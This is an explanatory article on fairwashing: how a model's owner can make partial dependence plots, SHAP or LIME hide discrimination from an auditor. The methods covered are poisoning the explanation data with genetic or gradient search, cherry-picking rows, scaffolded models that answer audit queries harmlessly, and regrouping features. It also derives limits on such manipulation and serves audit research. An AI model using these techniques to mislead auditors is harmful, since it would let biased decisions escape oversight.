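# Manipulating global explanations of machine learning models through poisoned data and fairwashing

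## Global explanations and how auditors use them

Banks, courts and hospitals use machine learning models to make or inform decisions about people. Many of these models are black boxes, meaning an outsider can submit an input and read the output but cannot inspect how the model works. Auditors often judge such a model by computing a global explanation, a summary of how the model uses a feature (one column of the data, such as income or sex) across a whole dataset. Since 2019, researchers have found several ways for a model's owner to make that summary look harmless while the model continues to discriminate.

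As an example, a lender uses a model to score loan applications between 0 and 1. The model gives 0.9 to anyone who earns 40,000 or more a year. Among people who earn less, it gives men 0.6 and women 0.2. Sex is a sensitive feature, meaning that the decision should not depend on it. The lender, or "the company", wants approval to use the model. The auditor decides whether to grant it and may only query the model. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) assumes much the same setting. The model's owner must give regulators and customers black-box access, and they are unlikely to approve a model they find to be biased.

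The auditor's simplest test needs no explanation. Demographic parity requires that a model favour both groups equally often, and Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, measure unfairness as the distance from it:

|P(ŷ = 1 | s = 1) − P(ŷ = 1 | s = 0)|

Here ŷ = 1 is a favourable prediction and s is the sensitive feature. For a model that outputs scores, the equivalent measure is the difference between the two groups' average scores. Suppose 40 of the company's 100 male applicants and 60 of its 100 female applicants earn less than 40,000. The men's average score is then 0.78 and the women's is 0.48, a gap of 0.30.

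The company can reply that the women in its files earn less, and that income is a legitimate ground for a lending decision. This is partly right. If the model gave everyone below the line the men's 0.6, the women's average would rise to 0.72, and the remaining gap of 0.06 would not be due to sex as such. The other 0.24 does come from the model's use of sex, but nobody can tell that from the gap alone.

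In *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022) describe an audit in which the auditor first obtains the model's outputs for every row of the company's data, split by the sensitive feature, and finds a gap. The company answers that the model does not explicitly use the feature. To check this, the auditor turns to an explanation, which requires rows with all their features. For privacy reasons, the two sides agree that the company will send only a sample. Asking for an explanation is sensible because a decision based on physical strength, to use Laberge and colleagues' example, will correlate with gender whatever the model does, and the auditor needs to know whether the model relied on strength or on gender. Pachl, Langer and colleagues, in *A View on Vulnerabilites*, list regulatory audits among the established uses of explanation methods. European data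 protection and AI rules add to the demand for them.

### Partial dependence plots

A partial dependence (PD) plot shows what the model's average output would be if every row had the same value of one feature and kept its own values of all the others. Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek (2021), in *Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning*, give the standard estimator. For a model f, a feature c, a value z and a dataset X of N rows,

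PD_c(X, z) = (1/N) × Σ f(row i of X, with feature c set to z), summed over i = 1 to N.

Three rows are enough to calculate the partial dependence of the lender's model on sex. The auditor sets sex to "woman" in every row, queries the model and averages the outputs, then does the same with "man".

| Row in the data | Score with sex set to woman | Score with sex set to man |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, earns 25,000 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
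| Man, earns 30,000 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Woman, earns 60,000 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.43 | 0.70 |

Six queries give a plot with two points, 0.27 apart, so the auditor can tell that the model uses sex without seeing its rule. For a numerical feature such as income, the auditor would compute the average prediction at each of several values and join the averages into a line. A flat line suggests that the model ignores the feature.

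Some of the rows that the auditor submits in this way describe people who could not exist. For example, setting age to 20 in every row will produce some 20-year-olds with thirty years of employment. The model still scores these rows, and the average includes their scores.

### LIME, SHAP and the background set

Two other widely used methods begin with a single decision. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, explains one prediction by fitting a simple model around it. For a woman who earns 30,000 and scored 0.2, the steps are:

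1. Make many copies of her application, each with some of its values changed at random.
2. Ask the black box to score every copy.
3. Give more weight to the copies that stay close to her real application.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a linear one with few features, to the weighted scores, and read its coefficients as the explanation.

A large coefficient on sex would mean that, in her neighbourhood, changing sex changes the score.

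*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which divides the difference between a prediction and a baseline prediction among the features. It does this using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing what a group of players earns together. If the baseline is a man who earns 60,000 and whom the model scores at 0.9, the woman's score of 0.2 is 0.7 lower, and SHAP splits that −0.7 between sex and income.

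SHAP does so by changing the baseline's features to the woman's one at a time. If sex changes first, the score stays at 0.9, since the model scores high earners the same regardless of sex. Changing income then drops it to 0.2, so sex gets 0 and income gets −0.7. If income changes first, the score falls from 0.9 to 0.6, and changing sex then lowers it to 0.2, so income gets −0.3 and sex gets −0.4. SHAP averages over all the orders, which gives −0.2 for sex and −0.5 for income. The two must add up to −0.7, the total change in the score.

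The attributions depend on the choice of baseline, here the man who earns 60,000. If the baseline were a man who earns 30,000, the woman would differ from him only in sex, and sex would get the whole difference of −0.4. Because any single baseline is arbitrary, SHAP normally averages over a collection of rows, called the background set. If that set consists of these two men, sex gets −0.3 and income −0.25.

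According to its documentation, the SHAP library measures a feature's contribution by treating the feature as missing, which it simulates by substituting values that the feature takes in a background set. The person who runs the software supplies this set. For tabular data, one component of SHAP keeps at most 100 of the set's rows by default and draws a sample if there are more. A company that gives the auditor 100 rows or fewer as the background set therefore chooses every baseline that the auditor will use.

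Lundberg and Lee originally handled missing features by taking the model's expected output given the remaining features. This is hard to compute, so they also offer a shortcut that assumes the features are independent. With the shortcut, the software fills in missing features with values from the background set without checking whether the combination is plausible, so it can also produce the 20-year-old with thirty years of employment.

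### From one decision to the whole model

An auditor wants to understand the whole model, and the explanation of one applicant's result reveals little about it. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore picked a small set of representative cases and showed the LIME explanation of each. SHAP values are easy to average. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) introduced a fast, exact way to compute them for tree-based models, and used it to combine the explanations of every case in a dataset into a picture of the whole model.

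SHAP values from many cases can be combined in more than one way. Adding up their sizes without the signs measures how much a feature moves predictions in either direction. Keeping the signs and averaging over many explained cases and many background rows gives the feature's global Shapley value. Signed values can cancel, so a feature that helps half the applicants and hurts the other half may average to zero. Laberge and colleagues keep the signs in their audit. They take one group as the cases to explain and the other as the background set, so that the global Shapley values of all the features add up to the demographic parity gap. The auditor can then see how much of the gap is attributed to sex and how much to income, which is what the dispute with the company was about.

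Another global method in this literature is permutation importance, which goes back to Leo Breiman's 2001 work on random forests. It shuffles one column of the data and measures how much worse the model predicts. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) expresses this as the ratio of the error after shuffling to the error before, so 1 means the model does not rely on the feature and 2 means shuffling the feature doubles the error.

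*Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) proposes accumulated local effects (ALE) plots as a fix for PD plots. The method divides a feature's range into short intervals. For the rows already in each interval, it changes the feature from the interval's lower edge to its upper edge and averages the resulting changes in the prediction. It then adds up these averages along the range. Because each row's value changes only a little, the model rarely has to score a person who could not exist. In Apley's simulations with two strongly correlated features, the ALE plots came close to the true effects, while the PD plots were badly wrong.

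### An explanation depends on a model and a dataset

All these methods need a model and data to query it with. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, write a global explanation as g(f, X), where g is a function of the model f and the dataset X. This dataset is the explanation data, which can differ from the data the company used to train the model.

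A PD plot depends on the dataset as well as the model f, though people tend to read it as a description of f alone. Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek call the dataset "a single point of failure". In the lender example, if the model stays the same but the incomes in the first two rows of the table change to 50,000 and 55,000, every score becomes 0.9, both averages are 0.90, and the PD plot for sex is flat. Women who earn 25,000 still get 0.2 when they apply, but the plot doesn't show this because none of the three rows contains a low earner.

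Aïvodji and colleagues gave the abuse of explanations its name. They define fairwashing as "promoting the false perception that a machine learning model respects some ethical values". They had in mind a company that fears an audit and shows the auditor a fairer-looking stand-in for its model. The word has since spread: *Fair Enough?* (2023) points out that it extends easily to the misuse of fairness techniques in general. In what follows it means presenting an unfair model as fair through a manipulated explanation, by whatever route. A company has several:

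- It can alter the values in the explanation data. Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek consider a developer who wants to hide what a model does and gives the auditor a doctored dataset. Their attack leaves the column under examination alone and edits the others, as with the incomes above.
- It can leave every value true and choose which rows to send. This is the method of Laberge and colleagues, whose company picks its sample so that SHAP gives little weight to the sensitive feature. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) carries the idea over to fairness metrics. It looks for evaluation samples on which a model meets a fairness requirement and which statistical tests cannot tell from the original data.
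- It can change how the model behaves on unrealistic inputs. Real applicants never send in such inputs and LIME and SHAP send them in quantity, so a model that recognises them can give them harmless answers. Slack and colleagues built models of this kind, known as scaffolded models.
- It can have the auditor examine a different object. Aïvodji and colleagues use a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the black box on most cases and treats the groups more equally. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) studies a platform that answers the audit with a manipulated model. Almost all the manipulation methods in its experiments could conceal the original model's whole demographic parity gap.
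- It can regroup the values of a feature before computing the explanation.

The last of these is the newest and looks the most innocent. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical lender that has wrongly rejected a 30-year-old. SHAP gives age a high importance when it is run on the raw ages, because 30 is low for that lender's data. The lender then sorts ages into "below 50" and "50 and above" and runs SHAP again on the same model. Being under 50 is common, so age now seems to matter much less. In US census data, sorting ages into twelve equal intervals moved age from first to fifth place in the explanation of one person's outcome. Merging White with Black or with Asian people in a single category could bring the importance of race close to zero. An auditor can forbid a company to pick its own rows, but forbidding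 age brackets is harder because analysts routinely use them for legitimate reasons.

### Poisoning the explanation data and poisoning the training data

"Data poisoning" usually means tampering with the examples from which a model learns, but in work on explanations it often means tampering with the data used to compute the explanation. Baniecki and Biecek distinguish the two in their notation. When a company poisons the explanation data, X becomes X′ and the model f stays the same, so the auditor sees g(f, X′) instead of g(f, X). Applicants' scores and the model's accuracy on other data don't change, and computing the same explanation on unaltered data would again show the model's reliance on sex.

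Poisoning the training data gives the company a different model, f′, which may score applicants differently. Using unmanipulated explanation data would not restore the old explanation, because the auditor would see g(f′, X), an explanation of the new model.

The same file is often used both to train a model and to explain it. Apley intends ALE plots to use the training sample, and according to the documentation of *kernelshap*, an R package for computing SHAP values, the background data are often a subset of the training data. The effect of editing such a file depends on when the company edits it. Suppose the company deletes most of the low earners. If it does so after training, the model still scores poor women at 0.2 and only the explanation improves. If it does so before training, the model is trained on the reduced file and may treat low earners differently, and the explanation is then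 computed from that same file. An auditor who receives the file and is told that it is the training data cannot tell from the file alone whether the deletion happened before or after training.

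## How far a change in the data can move an explanation

Changing two incomes flattened the PD plot in the three-row table above, but those two rows were most of the data. In a file of realistic size, the company would want to know how few rows it needs to alter, and the auditor would want to know how wrong the plot could be if some share of the rows is false. *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations* (Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2024) derives limits on how far changes in the data can move PD plots and two related explanations. The limits below assume that the model stays the same, and the paper has separate ones for changes to the model.

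### A model that checks whether two signs agree

The starting example is a model with two numerical features, x1 and x2. It outputs 1 if they have the same sign and 0 otherwise. The model depends on x1, because flipping the sign of x1 always flips the output.

When x1 is set to a positive value, the model outputs 1 for the rows where x2 is positive, so the PD plot of x1 stands at the share of rows with a positive x2. At a negative value of x1, it stands at the share of rows with a negative x2. The values of x1 in the file play no part. Suppose the file has 1,000 rows and x2 is always −1 or 1:

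| Rows with x2 = −1 | Rows with x2 = 1 | PD at negative x1 | PD at positive x1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 400 | 600 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1 |

When x2 is balanced around zero, the plot is a flat line at 0.5, as if the model ignored x1. Changing x2 from negative to positive in 100 rows turns the line into a step from 0.4 to 0.6. A company that wanted to hide the model's use of x1 would do the reverse. It would start with 400 negative and 600 positive values of x2, change 100 of the positive ones to negative, and hand over the flat plot.

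Baniecki and colleagues calculate the plot for an x2 distributed uniformly between a negative number a and a positive number b. Its value is b/(b − a) for positive x1 and −a/(b − a) for negative x1. The paper omits the minus sign from the second expression, which would make the probability negative. With a = −2 and b = 3, the values are again 0.6 and 0.4.

This manipulation works because x1 and x2 interact. Changing x1 from negative to positive raises the prediction for rows with a positive x2 and lowers it for the others, and the plot averages the two effects. If a feature had the same effect in every row, editing the other columns could only shift the whole line up or down. In *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for random samples that have not been manipulated. They show that a PD plot centred by subtracting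 its mean varies from sample to sample only through interactions. So a lender that took 0.1 off every woman's score, whatever her other features, could not hide this from the plot by editing incomes.

### Total variation distance and the limit for PD plots

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event. In the first two rows of the table, the event "x2 is positive" has probabilities 0.5 and 0.6, so the distance is 0.1. An equivalent definition is half the sum of the absolute differences,

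TV(p, p′) = ½ × Σ |p(x) − p′(x)|,

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous features. The distance runs from 0 to 1. For two files with equally many rows, it is the smallest share of rows that somebody would have to change to turn one file into the other.

Now suppose that the model's outputs always lie between −B and B. Let p be the distribution of all the features except the one on the plot's axis, and p′ the same distribution after the company has altered the data. The PD plot at a value z is the sum of f(z, x) × p(x) over all x, so altering the data moves it by

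|PD(z) − PD′(z)| = |Σ f(z, x) × (p(x) − p′(x))| ≤ B × Σ |p(x) − p′(x)| = 2B × TV(p, p′).

The inequality replaces every output with its largest possible size, and the last step is the definition of the distance. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) had made the same assumption about outputs for explanations of single predictions in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, and they point out that B = 1 is enough for classification models.

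With B = 1, the limit for the sign example is 0.2, twice the movement that occurred. The limit is loose because the formula allows outputs as low as −1, while the scores lie between 0 and 1. Subtracting ½ from every output removes this slack. It lowers the plot by ½ on both datasets, so the difference between them stays the same. But the outputs now lie between −½ and ½, so B is ½ and the limit becomes TV(p, p′). *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) uses the same shift in a proof about a different problem, where a quantity between 0 and M gives a gap of at most M times the distance.

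Each row has a weight of 1/N in the average and each score lies between 0 and 1, so altering k of the N rows can move the average by at most k/N. In the sign example, altering 100 of 1,000 rows moves the plot by exactly 0.1 at every value of x1, so no smaller limit could hold for all models.

Baniecki and colleagues add that a PD plot always stays within the range of the model's outputs, so a plot at 0.5 can move by at most 0.5 however much the data change. This cap is lower than the limit from their looser formula once the distance exceeds 0.25, and lower than the limit from the tighter one once it exceeds 0.5.

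An auditor usually cares about the difference between two points on the plot, such as the one for women and the one for men. The limit for a difference is twice the limit for a single point, because one point can rise while the other falls. This happened in the sign example, where altering a tenth of the rows moved the gap from 0 to 0.2.

For many models, a company can change the explanation much less than the general limit allows. Half of the lender's 200 applicants earn less than 40,000, and the PD plot for sex shows 0.55 for women and 0.75 for men. Under the general limit, altering as few as 20 rows might close this gap of 0.20. But the model scores women 0.4 lower than men at incomes below 40,000 and the same as men at higher incomes, so raising one low earner's recorded income to 40,000 or more narrows the gap by only 0.4/200, or 0.002. To close the gap, the company would therefore have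 to alter the rows of all 100 low earners.

### Conditional dependence

PD plots include people who could not exist. One way to avoid this is to average only over rows that already have roughly the right value, so the plot's value at age 20 is the model's average output for applicants who are about 20. Baniecki and colleagues call the result conditional dependence, while Apley calls it a marginal plot, or M plot.

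For the lender, the conditional dependence of the score on sex is given by the average scores for women and men, 0.48 and 0.78. The difference between them is the demographic parity gap, which includes the 0.06 that would remain if the model ignored sex. Apley compares this to omitted-variable bias in regression, where the effect of one variable is attributed to another that is correlated with it, and considers M plots of little use for finding the effect of a single feature.

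Conditional dependence has the same limit as the PD plot, except that the distance is now between the distributions of the other features among the rows near the chosen value. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 applicants are about 20 years old, and the company alters 25 of them. The PD plot for age can move by at most 0.025 at any point, because only 2.5% of the rows have changed. Among the applicants aged about 20, however, the distance is 0.5, so the conditional dependence at age 20 could move by as much as 0.5. The company could also edit the ages, which would change who counts as being about 20 but would not affect the PD plot for age, provided the auditor computes it at the same values.

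### Accumulated local effects

ALE plots add up small changes in the prediction along the axis, and a cap on the outputs does not limit how quickly they change. Baniecki and colleagues therefore assume a maximum steepness L: moving the input by one unit never changes the output by more than L. (Mathematicians call such a function L-Lipschitz.) At each point on the axis, the average slope must then lie between −L and L, and altering the data can shift it by at most 2L times the distance among the rows near that point. Adding up these shifts from the left end of the axis, x_min, gives

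|ALE(x) − ALE′(x)| ≤ 2L × (x − x_min) × (the largest distance at any point on the axis).

The limit for ALE plots grows along the axis, unlike the limits for PD plots and conditional dependence. If a score can change by at most 0.02 per year of age and the largest distance is 0.1, an ALE plot that starts at age 20 could be off by 0.04 at age 30 and by 0.16 at age 60. Subtracting a constant would not remove the factor of 2 here, because slopes can be negative as well as positive.

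This bound is often very loose, because it applies the largest distance to the whole axis. If the company rewrites every row in one narrow age band and no others, the distance is 1 inside the band and 0 outside it. The plot can then shift by at most 2L times the width of the band, but the bound is 2L times the length of the whole axis. The bound is also uninformative for models whose output jumps, such as decision trees or the lender's model with its jump at 40,000, because their L is infinite. Baniecki and colleagues list this as a limitation.

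### Random noise and deliberate attacks on three datasets

Baniecki and colleagues altered the data behind three neural networks to see how far explanations move in practice. The networks and the data came from *OpenXAI* (2022), a benchmark that supplies pretrained models for testing explanation methods.

| Dataset | Rows | Features | What the network predicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 9,871 | 23 | Whether a borrower will repay within two years | 74% |
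| Pima | 768 | 8 | Whether a patient has diabetes | 77% |
| Synthetic | 5,000 | 20 | An artificial label | 92% |

For each network, they picked the most important feature, the least important and one in the middle, and computed PD and conditional dependence at a low, a median and a high value of each. They then altered the two most important of the other available columns. In one condition they added random noise of varying strength. In the other, a genetic algorithm searched for values that would push the explanation at that point towards 0 or 1, while keeping each value within its feature's normal range. They ran everything five times.

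The search could change the explanation drastically in most cases on Pima, but it had little effect on Synthetic. PD was on average more robust than conditional dependence, and this held for HELOC too. That fits the arithmetic above, because an attacker can change the conditional dependence at one value by altering only the rows near it.

The difference between Pima and Synthetic is harder to explain. The limits depend on the share of rows altered, not their number, so Pima's much smaller size should not account for it. The number of columns may matter more, since two columns are a quarter of Pima's eight but only a tenth of Synthetic's twenty. Interactions could also be responsible, but Baniecki and colleagues leave their effect to future work.

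The failure on Synthetic is weak evidence that the network is hard to fool, because the search could use only two columns and may have missed better solutions. The success on Pima may also overstate what a company could do, because the search attacked each point separately and could produce a different dataset for each. A company has to submit one file that makes the whole plot look right, and one file can't always do that. In the sign example, the values at negative and positive x1 always add up to 1, so no file can raise both.

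### Why an auditor can rarely compute the limit

The auditor can't calculate this bound from the company's file alone, because the formula uses the distance between that file and an honest one. If the auditor knew that at most 1% of the rows were false, the bound would guarantee that every point on the PD plot was right to within 0.01, and every gap to within 0.02, for any model with scores between 0 and 1.

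An independent sample of real applicants would be of limited help to an auditor. Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues (2009) explain in *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification* that no method can reliably estimate total variation distance from samples for every pair of distributions. With continuous features, two untampered samples from the same population will typically have no row in common, so comparing them directly gives the maximum distance of 1. The paper does provide lower bounds that can be estimated from samples, and an auditor might use them to show that the company's data differ from the real population by at least some amount. But to trust the plot, the auditor needs an upper bound on that difference.

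A different distance might avoid this problem. In *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression*, Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024) wanted to pick small subsets of rows that still give accurate explanations, since random sampling can introduce enough error to change which features look most important. They state a similar bound with the maximum mean discrepancy, which is easier to estimate. Their version smooths the two datasets into densities and takes the square root of the total squared difference. As stated, though, the bound cannot hold for every model with bounded outputs. For example, incomes might be uniform between 0 and 200,000 in one file and between 200,000 and 400,000 in another. With incomes in thousands and little smoothing, the discrepancy is about 0.1, but a model that accepts only people who earn more than 200,000 would average 0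 on the first file and 1 on the second.

Total variation distance is also a poor guide to what an auditor would notice. Raising an income from 39,000 to 41,000 counts as much as raising it to 400,000, although the smaller edit is far harder to spot and benefits the company just as much. Adding one cent to every income can give a distance of 1 and leave the plot unchanged. If a company sends 100 true rows out of 1,000, the file is at a distance of 0.9 from the original. At that distance the bound rules out almost nothing, even if the company drew the rows fairly.

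When the rows are drawn fairly, the ordinary sampling error is a better yardstick. Heiß and colleagues show that the variance of a PD plot at a given point is the variance of the model's outputs there divided by the number of rows. For scores between 0 and 1, the standard deviation is at most about 0.016 with 1,000 rows and 0.05 with 100. In the sign example, altering a tenth of the rows moves the plot by 0.1 in either case. With 1,000 rows, that is more than six standard deviations, and an auditor with an honest plot for comparison would be right to be suspicious. With 100 rows, it is two, which the company could plausibly attribute to chance.

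## Poisoning the dataset behind a partial dependence plot

In the lender example, the company can see which incomes to edit because the model follows a short rule. The owner of a model with dozens of interacting features may not know which edits would flatten a plot. In 2021, Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek showed that an optimisation algorithm can find them. They treat the PD plot as a function of the whole dataset. A file with N rows and P columns is then one point in a space of N × P dimensions, and the algorithm moves this point until the plot has the desired shape. It leaves the model and the column on the plot's axis unchanged.

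### What the algorithm minimises

Let Z be the set of values at which the auditor computes the plot, X′ the original dataset and X the altered one. The paper measures the distance between two curves a and b by their average squared difference,

‖a − b‖ = (1/|Z|) × Σ (a(z) − b(z))², summed over the values z in Z.

A company that wants a particular curve T, such as a flat line, looks for the dataset that minimises

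L(X) = ‖PD_c(X) − T‖.

The paper calls this a targeted attack. It also describes a "robustness check", which has no target and pushes the plot as far as possible from the original:

L(X) = −‖PD_c(X) − PD_c(X′)‖.

The minus sign makes the algorithm maximise the distance, since it minimises by default. Honest developers can also run this version to see how much their own plot depends on the data.

The robustness check can increase the distance between the original and altered plots by shifting the whole curve up or down, which misleads nobody. Suppose a plot has the values 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. Raising them to 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 gives a distance of 0.04, while reversing them to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 gives only 0.027. The algorithm would choose the raised curve, although it has the same upward slope as the original. Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek therefore centre each curve by subtracting its mean before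 comparing them. The original and raised curves both become −0.1, 0 and 0.1, so the distance between them is 0, while the distance between the original and reversed curves stays at 0.027. When they left out the centring in a test on a neural network, the plot mostly shifted up or down.

### The genetic search

The more general of the paper's two algorithms is a genetic search, which imitates breeding. Each individual in the population is a complete dataset.

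1. Copy the original dataset many times and add random noise to each copy, more than in later rounds.
2. Pair up some of the datasets. Each pair produces a new one, which takes some of its columns from one parent and the rest from the other.
3. Add noise to every dataset, in proportion to each column's standard deviation. The company can freeze chosen columns and keep all values within their original range.
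4. Compute the PD plot and the loss L for every dataset.
5. Reduce the population to its starting size. A dataset with a lower loss is more likely to survive, and several of the best always do.
6. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds, then take the best dataset.

The paper's authors considered swapping rows instead of columns in step 2, but thought that this might move the datasets too far apart.

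The search needs only the model's outputs, so it works on any kind of model. It also works on other explanations that depend on a dataset, and Baniecki and Biecek later used it against SHAP. However, it needs many outputs. When Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues reran the attack in 2024, they used 100 datasets in each of 200 rounds. With those settings, 300 rows and a plot with 20 points, the model would have to score at least 120 million inputs. An outsider who pays for each query could not afford this, but a company that runs its own model probably could.

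### The gradient version

If the model's output changes smoothly with its inputs, as a neural network's does, the company can calculate which way to move each value. For the value in row i and column j, the slope of the targeted loss is

∂L/∂X_ij = (2 / (N × |Z|)) × Σ (PD_c(X, z) − T(z)) × ∂f(row i with feature c set to z)/∂X_ij, summed over z in Z.

The first factor in the sum is the plot's current error at z, and the second is how much a small change in this value affects the model's output for the row. The algorithm nudges the row to lower its output where the plot is too high and to raise it where the plot is too low. Each value affects several points on the plot, so the sum balances the changes needed at each. The Adam optimiser then adjusts all the values slightly at once and recalculates.

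Both versions of the attack start from the original data plus some noise. The gradient robustness check needs the noise to start because the old and new plots are identical on the original dataset, which makes every gradient zero. In repeated runs, this check tended to end at one of two opposite curves, probably depending on the starting noise.

Decision trees, whose output changes only in jumps, give no useful slopes, so the company has to use the genetic search for them.

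### Results on two datasets

Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek tested the attacks on two datasets. The first, *friedman*, is artificial. Its features are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the outcome is

y = 10 sin(π × x1 × x2) + 20 (x3 − 0.5)² + 10 x4 + 5 x5.

They attacked the plot for x1. When the plot is computed from the formula itself, its shape depends only on the values of x2, because x1 interacts with no other variable. With unpoisoned data, the curve rises by about 7 and then dips slightly. It would be flat if every x2 were 0, and if every x2 were 1 it would rise by 10 until x1 reached 0.5 and then fall back to its starting value.

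The second dataset, *heart*, contains patient records with five continuous and eight categorical features, and the models predict heart attacks. The attack targeted the plot for age and held the categorical features fixed, which left the other four continuous features to edit.

Against neural networks, the gradient attack could turn rising curves into falling ones on both datasets. The next table gives the average distance the robustness check achieved for networks of different sizes. It covers networks trained on the ordinary data and networks trained on the same data plus eight columns of random noise. The figures are rescaled, so they are comparable within a dataset but not between the two.

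| Layers × neurons per layer | friedman | friedman + 8 noise columns | heart | heart + 8 noise columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 8 | 25 | 71 | 11 | 16 |
| 2 × 8 | 33 | 47 | 8 | 28 |
| 3 × 8 | 75 | 89 | 10 | 43 |
| 2 × 32 | 100 | 204 | 32 | 125 |
| 3 × 32 | 98 | 176 | 41 | 227 |
| 1 × 128 | 54 | 39 | 6 | 25 |
| 3 × 128 | 97 | 156 | 134 | 311 |

Larger networks were broadly more vulnerable, as the paper concludes, but depth seems to matter more than width. On *heart*, the attack was least effective against a single layer of 128 neurons and most effective against three such layers. The noise columns made the attack more effective in every case but one. They give the attacker more values to edit, and a network that has fitted some of the noise will respond to those edits. The largest figure, 311, is the least certain, with a standard deviation of 283 over 30 runs.

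For other kinds of model, the researchers used the genetic search. A linear model on *friedman* did not move at all, as expected, because each feature has the same effect in every row. The most vulnerable models were support vector machines on *friedman* and single decision trees on *heart*. Models that combine many trees gave a less tidy result:

| Number of trees | Boosting, friedman | Random forest, friedman | Boosting, heart | Random forest, heart |
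|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 57 | 233 | 1 | 62 |
| 20 | 114 | 219 | 3 | 55 |
| 40 | 157 | 219 | 29 | 29 |
| 80 | 176 | 201 | 70 | 21 |
| 160 | 189 | 216 | 152 | 14 |
| 320 | 210 | 209 | 321 | 13 |

Boosting adds each tree to correct the errors of those before it, so a boosted model with more trees follows its training data more closely. A random forest averages separately trained trees, so adding trees smooths out their individual quirks. This probably explains why the two columns for *heart* show opposite trends. The paper's general claim that complexity makes explanations vulnerable holds for boosting, but the number of trees is a poor measure of complexity in forests.

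These figures represent small changes in the plots. The paper reports the *heart* distances multiplied by a million, and each distance is an average of squares. If the table follows that definition, a score of 321 means that the centred plot for age typically moved by about 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a score of 1 means that it moved by 0.001. Even the single decision tree's score of 798 means a movement of less than 0.03. An auditor would hardly notice such a change unless the original curve was nearly flat. The search may have missed more effective poisoned datasets, though, so the table can't show that the boosted model or the forest is safe.

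### The heart-attack audit

The paper's audit example uses a support vector machine trained on the *heart* data. The model should not use a patient's sex, although sex may help predict heart attacks. An auditor plans to check this with a PD plot for sex, and the developer supplies the data.

In one version, a developer who wants approval alters three columns, leaves sex and the other nine untouched, and gives the auditor a file on which the dependence is about 0.5. The plot appears to show that the model treats the sexes evenly. The auditor approves the model, and patients receive predictions from it unchanged.

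In the other version, the developer wants the model to look unfair and alters the same three columns differently, which raises the dependence to about 0.7. Somebody might do this to discredit a model, so an alarming plot is no more conclusive than a reassuring one if its data come from an interested party.

The paper's text gives one plot height for each dataset, not one for each sex. Its experiment without centring suggests that a plot's height is easier to change than its shape, but height alone is not evidence of discrimination. If the plot is at 0.7 for both men and women, the model predicts more heart attacks on this dataset, but equally for both sexes.

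### How much the data changed

Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek suggest that a person looking at the altered data might not notice the changes, and they cite as evidence the Jensen-Shannon distance between the original and altered columns. This distance is calculated for each column by averaging the old and new distributions, measuring the Kullback-Leibler divergence of each from that average, averaging the two results and taking the square root. It is 0 for identical distributions and, in its usual form, 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

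In their age example, one altered file makes the predicted risk appear to rise with age, and another makes it appear to fall. The mean distance is 0.027 for the rising curve and 0.021 for the falling one. The attack changed only two of the thirteen columns, resting blood pressure and maximum heart rate, and the zeros from the other columns lower the mean. For the rising curve, a mean of 0.027 over thirteen columns is a total of 0.35, or about 0.18 for each altered column. If the researchers left age out of the mean, the figure is 0.16.

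If both distributions were bell curves of the same width, a distance of 0.16 to 0.18 would mean a shift of roughly 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. That is about five or six times the standard error of the difference in means between two honest samples of 300 patients, so an auditor with an independent sample from the same hospital could detect it. In the audit example, the attack spread its changes over three columns. The concealing file's mean distance of 0.026 works out at about 0.11 per altered column, which would be harder to spot.

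The distance also compares one column at a time, so it ignores relationships between columns. Suppose a lender's model disadvantages women only if they have both low income and low savings. It scores these women 0.2, men with low income and low savings 0.6, and everyone else 0.9. Of 100 applicants, 50 have both low income and low savings, and the other 50 have neither. The PD plot for sex shows 0.55 for women and 0.75 for men.

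Now the company reorders the savings column so that everyone with a low income has high savings, and everyone with a high income has low savings. No row combines low income with low savings any more, and the plot is flat at 0.9. Each column still contains the same values, so its Jensen-Shannon distance from the original is 0. An auditor who checked only the columns' averages, ranges and histograms would find nothing wrong. Checking how income and savings are related would expose the trick at once, because the poor now have more savings than the rich. Reordering the savings in only some of the rows would be harder to detect.

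The last section's limits on how far the plot can move don't help against the paper's attacks. These attacks add noise to every row, so the altered dataset is at the maximum total variation distance from the original.

### What the experiments leave open

The attack assumes that the auditor has never seen the original data, which Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek name as their first limitation. They also assume that the developer can change the data arbitrarily, as is the case in many audits. However, the attack's loss function has no penalty for implausible changes. Even when each value stays within its column's range, the combination of values can be odd, such as a very high maximum heart rate in a very frail patient. They suggest adding a penalty for large changes in the data, which would probably make the attack weaker and harder to detect.

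The datasets are small. The researchers tried larger ones but left them out because they felt that including them might look like exaggeration, since more columns give an attacker more ways to alter the data. They add that people usually compute these explanations on 100 to 1,000 rows.

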